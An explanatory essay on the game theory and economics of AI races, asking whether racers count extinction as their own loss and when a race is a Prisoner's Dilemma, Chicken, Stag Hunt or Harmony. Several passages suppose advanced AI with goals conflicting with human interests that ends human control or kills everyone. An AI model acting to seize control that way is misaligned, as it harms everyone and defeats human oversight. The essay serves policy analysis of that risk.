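# Whether decision-makers in AI races count extinction as a loss to themselves

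## What would it mean for a racer to count extinction as its own loss?

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be first to build artificial intelligence (AI) that equals or exceeds people at most kinds of work. Several leaders of the competing companies say that such systems could kill everyone, themselves included. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic kept building AI after their chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in May 2023. The one-sentence statement calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

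On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus that American companies must file before they first sell stock to the public. In it, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) singles out this warning. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders as saying they started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company wants investors to fund a race while it admits that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

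The usual answer to this puzzle comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Game Theory*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, explains that members of a group can each follow their own rational incentives and end up with a worse result than one they could all have had. This happens only in some games. Whether it happens in an AI race depends on how the racers rank the possible outcomes, and a racer who counts extinction as its own loss may rank them differently from one who does not.

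### What a catastrophe would be

A catastrophe here means an AI failure that kills everyone or permanently ends human control, including the developer's. In TIME in 2023, Katja Grace set out the simplest argument that this could happen, which is that developers may create systems much smarter than people, with goals that conflict with human interests and the ability to pursue them. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who now works on AI safety, puts the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* also reports that critics call such predictions speculative and that most researchers and industry leaders give lower odds.

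In an ordinary arms race, one side can win by spending more and getting ahead, and the other side bears the loss. Grace argues that the winner of this race may be the AI itself, in which case being first protects nobody. The developer also has nowhere to escape to. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) cites a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to Elon Musk that the AI could follow people to another planet.

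Many harms from AI do not fall on winner and loser alike. If a government uses AI to break into a rival's networks, the rival suffers and the government gains. If a rival wins the race with a system it controls, the loser may be much worse off, but people are still alive and some of them are in charge. Winner and loser end up in the same position only if people lose control of the system itself.

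### Payoffs and best responses

The simplest model of a race has two sides and two choices. Each side can race, which means pushing ahead at speed, or pause, which means holding back while the risk is high. A *payoff* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is by the player's own lights. Four outcomes are possible, and by convention each has a letter, after the names "reward", "temptation", "sucker" and "punishment" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains:

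- R: both sides pause.
- T: the player races alone.
- S: the player pauses alone, while the rival races.
- P: both sides race.

In the table the first side's payoff stands first in each cell.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First side pauses** | R, R | S, T |
| **First side races** | T, S | P, P |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the rival's choice. A player finds its best response by comparing T with R if the rival pauses, and P with S if the rival races. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome need not be good for anyone.

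Racing alone (T), racing together (P) and pausing alone (S) all carry a risk of catastrophe. Pausing alone is risky because the rival's AI can kill the side that paused. A joint pause (R) carries no such risk, at least in the simple models. Counting extinction as one's own loss therefore lowers the payoffs for T, P and S and leaves R unchanged. Which game results depends on how far each of the three payoffs falls, so a racer's fear of death does not by itself determine whether it is rational to stop.

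### Four games

Two comparisons with two possible results each give four kinds of game. The last column leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Order of payoffs | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | race | race | joint race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | race | pause | one side races, the other pauses |
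| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | pause | race | joint pause; joint race |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | pause | pause | joint pause |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with a story about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each decides alone whether to give their cap away. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each ends up with 2, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If only one gives a cap away, the giver has 0 and the other has 3. Each does better by keeping their cap whatever the other does, so both keep the cap they like less.

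Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. *Social Dilemmas* finds the same structure in a school party that needs refreshments. A busy parent would most like somebody else to bring them. The parent would next prefer to share the work, then to do all of it, and the worst outcome is that nobody brings anything and there is no party. A parent who is sure that the others will do nothing therefore does all the work, while one who is sure that they will do it brings nothing. The equilibria are unequal, and the parents may disagree about who should do the work.

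In the Stag Hunt, also called the trust dilemma, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice if the other hunter does too and the worst if he does not. The hunters therefore need assurance about each other, which *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes as the main contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer's version is a duplex whose builder may have used extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles, but if the materials are bad, one lit candle on either side burns down the whole building. A tenant living there alone would never take the chance. But if the neighbour is already lighting candles, the tenant's own candles don't change whether the house burns, so he may as well enjoy some too. Both tenants lighting candles is therefore an equilibrium, and so is neither lighting any. Conitzer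 finds the first equilibrium crazy and suggests that people could reach it only by habit, having always lit tiny, harmless candles and carried on when the shops began to stock only very large ones.

The game called Harmony hardly looks like a problem, because each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does. For example, when two drivers approach each other in fog, each is safer with headlights on. In an AI race with this structure, a racer would pause without a treaty and without knowing anything about its rival.

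*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies another payoff order, Deadlock (T > P > R > S), in a single round of its race game. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever its rival does, but in Deadlock both sides also prefer racing together to pausing together.

People who write about AI races disagree about which game an AI race is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship as Chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. At a meeting in October 2026 that Conitzer attended, some participants framed the decision to start recursive self-improvement (letting an AI system design a better one, which then designs a better one still) as a sort of Prisoner's Dilemma, and others said this was inaccurate. Part of the disagreement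 disappears once it is clear which facts about the player each side has in mind.

### Likelihood, severity and the difference one's own choice makes

People arguing about AI races often treat three separate questions as one: how likely a player thinks catastrophe is, how bad it would be for that player, and whether the player's own choice changes the likelihood.

Likelihood is a belief about the world, while severity depends on what the player cares about, such as its own life, its family, the survival of the species, or perhaps only the next election. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of extinction and disagree completely about what is at stake for them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, but we can't tell from that estimate how much he would give up to avoid it.

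In his model, Conitzer multiplies the chance of catastrophe by its size to get the expected damage from one project. He measures this damage relative to the benefit of going ahead, which he sets at 1. An expected damage of 1.5 could mean a 15% chance of a loss ten times as large as the benefit, or a 1.5% chance of a loss a hundred times as large. If a decision-maker gives the loss no weight, the expected damage to them is zero, however likely the catastrophe is.

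The remaining consideration is the difference one's own choice makes. An outcome that will happen whatever someone does gives them no reason to choose one action over another, however bad it is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, compares Anthropic's stock with its bonds and observes that the two perform identically if the company kills everyone. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore extinction, even if they would mind dying.

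How much a racer adds to the risk of catastrophe depends on what its rival does. If the rival pauses, racing raises the risk from zero to the *lone-racer risk*, the chance of catastrophe when only one side races. If the rival races, racing too moves the risk only from the lone-racer risk to the *joint-race risk*, the chance when both race. Conitzer considers the two simplest assumptions about how much risk a second racer adds. Either the dangers of the two projects add up, so that two are twice as dangerous as one, or the second project adds no danger, because AI of this kind is either always fatal or never fatal. The table shows his payoffs, and their order determines the names in the last column.

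| Expected damage from one project | Do the dangers add up? | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | yes | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Deadlock |
| 0.75 | yes | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.5 | yes | −0.5 | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | Harmony |
| 1.5 | no | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Stag Hunt |

The last two rows of the table have the same likelihood and severity, and in both the player counts the whole expected loss. They differ in whether the dangers from the two projects add up. If they do, pausing is best whatever the rival does, but if they don't, a player who expects the rival to race will race too. Chicken is not in the table, and it can arise in this set-up only if two projects together are more than twice as dangerous as one. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between his two assumptions.

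*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with an AI race in which the players' risks do not add together. In the standoff, a side that refrains from striking first keeps the peace, so the damage from war affects its decision. Suppose a first strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy and reduces the attacker's payoff by 1 whether or not it succeeds. By the paper's formula, if failure means a loss of 10, the gain from success must exceed 12 for striking to be worthwhile; if failure means a loss of 100, the gain must exceed 102. In the paper's AI race, waiting does not change the chance of disaster, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. This result depends on the premise that the rival will go ahead anyway and that its project carries the full danger. The size of the disaster matters again if a player's pause would lead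 the rival to pause too, or if slowing down would make the joint race less dangerous.

A player may also believe that its own racing makes everyone safer. In her TIME essay, Grace compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he can sprint more carefully than Bob. This person may fear drowning as much as anyone else, and his mistake, if he is making one, is about how his sprint affects the ice.

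### Whose payoffs they are

The players in these models are usually companies or countries, such as Anthropic or China, which cannot fear death. A payoff is a ranking of outcomes that somebody acts on, so it belongs to the people who decide: a chief executive, a majority of a board, or a head of government and a few advisers.

Anthropic's prospectus is unusually clear about who that is. Investors can own a large part of the company without controlling its decisions (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. They settle by majority how to cast those votes, so any four of them can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. The payoff that a model assigns to Anthropic therefore represents how a dozen or so people rank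 the outcomes. Shareholders and everyone else may rank them differently. Grace remarks that for most people it hardly matters whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal.

A state's decision-maker also changes over time. A new president or party leader can rank the outcomes of the same rivalry differently, which changes the game even if the weapons and laboratories stay the same. Modeling the state as one lasting player with fixed payoffs leaves this out.

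A racer can also count extinction as its own loss without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that payoffs may stand for any goals, and that people who each pursue an unselfish goal can still end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two leaders who cared only about the future of humanity would face one if each were convinced that the other side's victory would ruin that future and thought the risk of catastrophe was small enough to accept.

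The two leaders can also have different payoffs. Suppose one dreads extinction and would pause if the rival did (R > T), but would rather race than be the only one to pause (P > S). The rival dismisses the danger and races regardless. Knowing this, the first leader races too. If both would have preferred a joint pause, the outcome is that of a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though only the rival has Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The encyclopedia's term for this is a common knowledge Prisoner's Dilemma. The first leader would pause against such a rival only if they preferred pausing alone to a joint race (S > P), which requires that a second racer add enough danger to outweigh the gains from racing.

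## How much of the loss falls on the person who decides?

Economists distinguish the *private loss*, the part of the harm that the decision-maker counts, from the *social loss*, the harm to everyone. The owner of a factory that pollutes a river may live upstream and lose nothing. If someone's AI kills everyone, they die too, but their life is a tiny fraction of the social loss.

### One life and eight billion

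American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). The table uses this figure to illustrate what a 10% risk of extinction would cost, depending on whose lives count. For simplicity, it applies the figure to everyone in the world.

| Whose lives count | Number of people | Share of those alive | Expected loss from a 10% risk |
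|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker alone | 1 | almost none | $1 million |
| Everyone in the United States | 340 million | about 4% | $340 trillion |
| Everyone in China | 1.4 billion | about 17% | $1.4 quadrillion |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 100% | $8 quadrillion |

The $10 million is a *value of statistical life*, which measures what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job for an extra $1,000. Together they receive $10 million and on average one of them will die, but none of them has agreed to die for $10 million. Polborn (2025) notes in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that the figure describes the trade-offs people make at low probabilities, and that few would sell their life for that sum.

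The method is unreliable when the risk is large. Multiplying $10 million by 10% assumes that a 10% risk is exactly a thousand times as bad as a 0.01% risk. But most people don't have $1 million to pay to remove a 10% risk. They would probably ask for much more than that to accept the risk, since they couldn't use the money if they died, and many would refuse any sum as the risk approached certainty. The $8 quadrillion is about seventy times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The ratios between the rows are more reliable than the dollar amounts, because they come from counting people.

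If the American government gave full weight to all its citizens and none to anyone else, it would leave out about 96% of the people alive today. The Chinese government, doing the same, would leave out about 83%. Both would also leave out everyone not yet born, which some philosophers think is by far the largest omission. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes their reasoning before rejecting it: if humanity could one day support more than 10²³ lives, even a minuscule reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of people now.

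Yet a government can ignore foreigners and future people and still have reason to spend a great deal on AI safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per head in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations' welfare counts for nothing.

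Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a similar argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), which covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for ordinary safety rules, and conclude that the government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of Americans alive today. Concern for future generations has only a limited role in their case because the benefit to living people is already so large. On the figures in the table, a programme that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $3.4 trillion to people in the United States alone.

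The argument is weakest in assuming that a programme can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by that much, which is hard to establish in advance. If one can, a government that refuses to pay for it can't be refusing just because it puts its own citizens first. Either its leaders think the risk is much smaller, or they are giving those citizens less weight than the government already does when it sets rules for roads and workplaces.

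### What a company's owners can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a project with a 10% risk of extinction. The shareholders' expected financial loss is $100 billion. The expected loss to everyone alive, by the table's method, is 80,000 times as large.

Courts and insurers normally make companies bear more of the harm they cause to others. An oil company that spills oil has to compensate the people it harms, so it has a reason to take care. If it buys insurance, the insurer has a reason to inspect its rigs and charge more when they are unsafe. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue and no owner or insurer would be left to pay, so removing limited liability would not help. A government that wanted companies to pay for this risk would have to charge them before the disaster, for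 instance through a tax on dangerous projects.

Liability can still discourage accidents that people survive, and some of the precautions it encourages may also reduce the risk of extinction. But a company's financial loss is limited here too. Once a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt the company, its shareholders lose no more money if the disaster is ten times worse, or even if it causes human extinction.

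Limited liability would not save a company's shareholders and executives from dying in an extinction. Most shareholders have no say in an AI project, so the private loss that affects the decision is mostly the chief executive's own death, plus however much the executive cares about everyone else's. Even a company that counts extinction as a loss to itself may go ahead when it has competitors. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a market above a critical size race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected value.

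### Growth against extinction

The calculations so far have counted only the loss, but someone who counts one eight-billionth of the loss may also count only one eight-billionth of the gain. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a planner who can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but may kill everyone. In Jones's simplest model, population size does not affect the planner's decision, because everyone enjoys the growth and everyone runs the risk. A planner who cared about only 4% of humanity would therefore stop the AI at the same moment as one who cared about everybody. Private and social interests differ when the decision-maker's share of the gain is larger or smaller than their share of the loss.

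The planner's rule is to keep running the AI as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the chance of extinction from one more year of use, g is the yearly growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at the current level c. Jones puts the value of a year of life for a typical American at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6. He supposes that the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", since he only wants to show how the trade-off works. With these numbers, the planner should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

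How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure it with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume.

At a γ of 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the planner stops. This takes 40 years and exposes humanity to a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a γ of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. At a γ of 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never start at any of these values of γ, because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is already more than 10%.

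Jones also considers a one-off gamble, in which all the risk comes when the AI is switched on. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which the planner should still switch it on. "Longer lives" means that the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
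|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite riches justify only a small risk of extinction, because people who are comfortable are already near it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the planner is weighing years of life against years of life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

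Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If γ is 2 and the AI brings infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers Jones's acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If the AI also lengthens lives, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

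As Jones points out, these figures assume a planner who treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are the same to a person who cares only about their own survival, but in the second case the other 90% can live on and have children. Many people think extinction is worse for this reason, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than the table allows. Because Jones's planner compares the two cases as a selfish individual would, the figures are a better guide to private interests than to what humanity as a whole should accept.

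### A longer life as the prize

The columns with longer lives describe the most attractive part of the bargain for anyone who expects to die of old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people now alive may gain from accepting a high risk of catastrophe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die before long without a dangerous operation, but whom the operation may kill at once. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure ageing, and about 170,000 people die every day without it.

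His simplest calculation assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence is safe and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they can expect about 1,400. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit falls to 33%.

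The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. With a 3% annual discount rate and the other assumptions unchanged, the limit is about 44%. People may also dislike the gamble itself. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although their expected remaining life would be the same.

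Decision-makers can usually delay launching a system to give researchers time to make it safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimates how long it is worth waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay for people now alive is about eight months when the initial risk is 20% and a little over nine years when it is 50%. Discounting at 3% lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

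The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If success would add 20 years, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33%, and someone with 10 years left up to 67%. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Many national leaders are both old and rich. Their wealth gives them more to lose and less to gain from economic growth, but their age makes a cure for ageing more urgent.

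A selfish leader's interests can therefore differ from humanity's even though the same event would destroy both. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. For this reason, according to the paper, spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, an actor who would have waited at a risk of 50% might go ahead once better techniques had lowered it to 30%, when humanity might have preferred to wait.

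In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's argument counts only people alive today, which he finds striking in a philosopher known for his work on the far future. He also objects that it assumes people care mainly about their own well-being, when he cares about future generations. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not accept even 1%. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

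In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of existing people and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reply is that people do have such wishes, but that many also want their parents to live well, which is a reason to hurry.

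The argument leaves out too much to settle what humanity should do, as Bostrom more or less concedes. It is more convincing as a prediction of what a selfish person might do, provided that person expects superintelligence to cure ageing within their lifetime. The prediction weakens if ordinary medicine looks likely to succeed first. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90% without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, since most people could still expect to be alive.

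It is also hard to explain a race with this argument, because a person who wants to live for centuries needs somebody to build a safe superintelligence, but not necessarily their own company or country. If a rival would share the cure for aging, the rival's safe win is nearly as good for that person as a win by their own side. The hope of escaping old age is therefore a reason to oppose a long worldwide pause, but a much weaker reason to cut corners to finish first.

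### What savers seem to expect

How much people save depends partly on the future they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this to ask whether investors expect AI to change the world soon. A person who thinks everyone will be dead in ten years has little reason to save for retirement. Someone who expects AI to make them very rich also has little reason to save, since they will need the money less later than now. In both cases, lenders demand a higher interest rate.

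A standard textbook formula puts the two effects together. Leaving inflation aside, the interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + h + γ × g

where ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills them, g is the growth they expect, and γ is the same curvature of utility as before. Suppose that ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2% with no risk of catastrophe. The interest rate is then 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 2% would raise it to 5%, and expected growth of 10% with no such risk would raise it to 11%.

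Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the growth part of the argument by comparing countries. They find that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. The extinction part is harder to check, because nobody has data on markets before an extinction. When they first published the argument in January 2023, they concluded from low long-term rates that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or fatal, within 30 years. Most of the progress that led company heads to talk openly about slowing down came later, so this conclusion is weak evidence of what investors expect in 2026.

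The formula includes the likelihood of a catastrophe but not its severity, so low interest rates would not show that people are indifferent to extinction. Savings are worthless to people after they die, however much they dreaded death, so that dread does not affect the rate. Rates also reflect the beliefs of millions of savers, and the few people who decide how fast to build AI are too small a part of the market to affect rates. Anyone who expects to live for centuries also has a reason to save more, which makes rates harder to interpret.

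### The ratio of loss to gain

Whether a person goes ahead depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for them compared with how good it would be to win. Let W be the value of winning safely and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, both as the decision-maker sees them, and let a pause count as zero. Someone who has no rivals and faces a risk p of catastrophe should go ahead if

(1 − p) × W > p × D

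Equivalently, D/W must be less than (1 − p)/p. At a risk of 10%, the person should hold back if D is more than nine times W. Multiplying both W and D by a thousand doesn't change the decision. Polborn uses this fact in his model of competing developers, where a catastrophe counts as −1 for every player and only the value of the prize varies between them.

So even though the rest of the world would lose 8 billion times as much, a selfish person's D may still be large enough to matter. The table compares D with four prizes that such a person might hope for. The two rows about money use the utility function from Jones's model with a γ of 2, which assigns 0 to death, 6 to an average American's life, and 7 to a life of infinite consumption. The other two rows use Bostrom's life expectancies without discounting.

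| What a selfish decision-maker hopes to win | D ÷ W | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited money, for an average American | 6 | 14% |
| Unlimited money, for someone who already consumes 100 times as much | 699 | 0.14% |
| 60 more years of life instead of 40 | 2 | 33% |
| 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | 0.03 | 97% |

The second row most closely describes a billionaire who wants only to be richer. They already have almost everything that money can buy, so a 1% risk of extinction is far too high for them, even if they don't care about anyone else. An idealist who believed that a safe AI would end poverty and disease for billions of people might think extinction only twice as bad as success would be good, and accept a risk of up to a third. The selfish billionaire would accept that risk only if the prize included something other than money, such as a longer life or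 the satisfaction of keeping a rival from winning.

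## When is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, and when is it Chicken?

Someone with no rivals weighs only the value of a safe win (W), the size of the loss in a catastrophe (D) and the risk of catastrophe when racing alone (p). Someone with a rival must also weigh the value of the rival's safe win (L), which is usually negative, and the risk of catastrophe when both race (q).

### The four payoffs

Suppose that two equally capable sides see the stakes in the same way. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Their payoffs are then:

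- R (both pause): 0
- T (racing alone): (1 − p) × W − p × D
- S (pausing alone): (1 − p) × L − p × D
- P (both race): (1 − q) × (W + L)/2 − q × D

In the last three lines, the first term is the player's expected payoff without a catastrophe, and the second is the expected loss from one. T and S contain the same expected loss, p × D, because a catastrophe kills both sides, including the one that pauses.

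With the invented numbers W = 10, L = −10, p = 5% and q = 30%, the table shows what happens as the player counts a catastrophe as a larger loss.

| D | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | −10 | −3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 100 | 4.5 | 0 | −14.5 | −30 | Chicken |
| 300 | −5.5 | 0 | −24.5 | −90 | Harmony |

When D is 10, a catastrophe is no worse for the player than losing to the rival. Racing is better whatever the rival does, but both sides end up with −3 each when they could have had 0. *GT-HarmBench* includes a Prisoner's Dilemma with limited stakes like these, in which two states decide whether to restrain drones that kill without human confirmation. A state that builds alone gains a decisive edge in the air. If both build, they face a constant risk of misfires, which is bad for both but far short of extinction.

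When D is 100, the game is Chicken. The player still gains by racing against a rival who pauses, but if the rival races, pausing gives −14.5 and racing gives −30, so the player does better to let the rival win. When D is 300, the player prefers to pause whatever the rival does.

The exact boundaries come from comparing the expected gain from racing with the expected loss from the risk it adds. If the rival pauses, racing offers a 95% chance of winning 10, which is worth 9.5, and adds 5 percentage points of risk. The expected loss, 0.05 × D, exceeds 9.5 when D is above 190. If the rival races, racing too also gains 9.5, by replacing a likely defeat with an even contest, but it adds 25 percentage points of risk. The expected loss is then 0.25 × D, which exceeds 9.5 when D is above 38. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when D is below 38, Chicken between 38 and 190, and Harmony above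 190.

Now suppose that the second racer adds no risk, so that q is also 5%. A player still gains 9.5 by joining a race that the rival has already started, and now loses nothing by joining, so the player will join however large D is. The game is therefore never Chicken or Harmony. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt at D = 190, because above that value a player still prefers to pause if the rival pauses.

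### The rule for two racers

For any values of p and q, as long as losing is exactly as bad as winning is good (L = −W), two conditions decide which game it is:

- The player prefers to pause against a rival who pauses if p × D > (1 − p) × W.
- The player prefers to pause against a rival who races if (q − p) × D > (1 − p) × W.

The right-hand sides are the same, so which preference changes first depends only on whether the first racer or the second adds more risk. The first adds p and the second adds q − p, so the second adds more if q is greater than 2p.

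| Effect of the second racer | Games as D grows |
|---|---|
| Adds no risk (q = p) | Prisoner's Dilemma, then Stag Hunt |
| Less than doubles the risk | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Harmony |
| Exactly doubles the risk | Prisoner's Dilemma, Harmony |
| More than doubles the risk | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Harmony |

Counting extinction as one's own loss raises D, which moves the player to the right along one of these rows but doesn't determine which row the player is in. However much a racer dreads extinction, the game is Chicken only if the rivalry itself also makes AI more dangerous.

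The rule also excludes Chicken for the most pessimistic players. Someone who thinks one project has a 60% chance of killing everyone can't believe that a second would more than double the risk, because no risk exceeds 100%. Chicken is more likely for someone who thinks one careful project would probably be safe but two hurried ones would not.

### Does a second racer add danger?

The simplest reason to think so is that two projects produce two systems, and either could fail. But this can't produce Chicken by itself. If each project has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, slightly less than double. With the numbers above, the game would be a Stag Hunt for D between 190 and 200 and Harmony for D above 200.

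The race is Chicken only if each project makes the other more dangerous. If both systems can kill everyone, a small increase is enough, since raising each project's risk from 5% to 5.2% brings the total just past 10%. A joint risk of 30% would require about 16% from each. If only the winner's system can kill everyone, the race has to more than double that system's risk, from 5% to over 10%.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons why haste would have this effect. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replace them. Tests also lose much of their value, because finding out that a system is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop. And new laws and agreements between governments take time, which a race doesn't allow.

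In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect a race to shift resources, such as people and computers, from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. They add that methods for controlling one system may not work on a far more powerful one, so developers who move quickly from one to the other have little time to find new methods.

A side that pauses can use the time to make its rival safer. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a model in which each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, the rival puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first. An unsafe system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of permanently locking in a mediocre arrangement. The player should still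 put everything into safety, because making the rival's victory half safe is worth more than an even chance of an unsafe victory. Grace warns that the model is probably not very good and that its results change with the numbers, but it shows that the second racer adds danger partly by giving up safety work.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Some researchers believe they can learn to control advanced AI only by studying it, in which case slowing down would also delay safety research. If nobody has any idea how to control a superintelligence, a few more months of care won't help much, and a single project is already about as dangerous as two. If nine companies are already racing, a tenth may hardly change how much the others hurry.

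Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that a country whose opponent is already racing would add only slightly to the danger by racing too. They reply that nobody is ever certain that an opponent will race no matter what, and that a country can make its opponent less likely to race by not racing itself. They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain.

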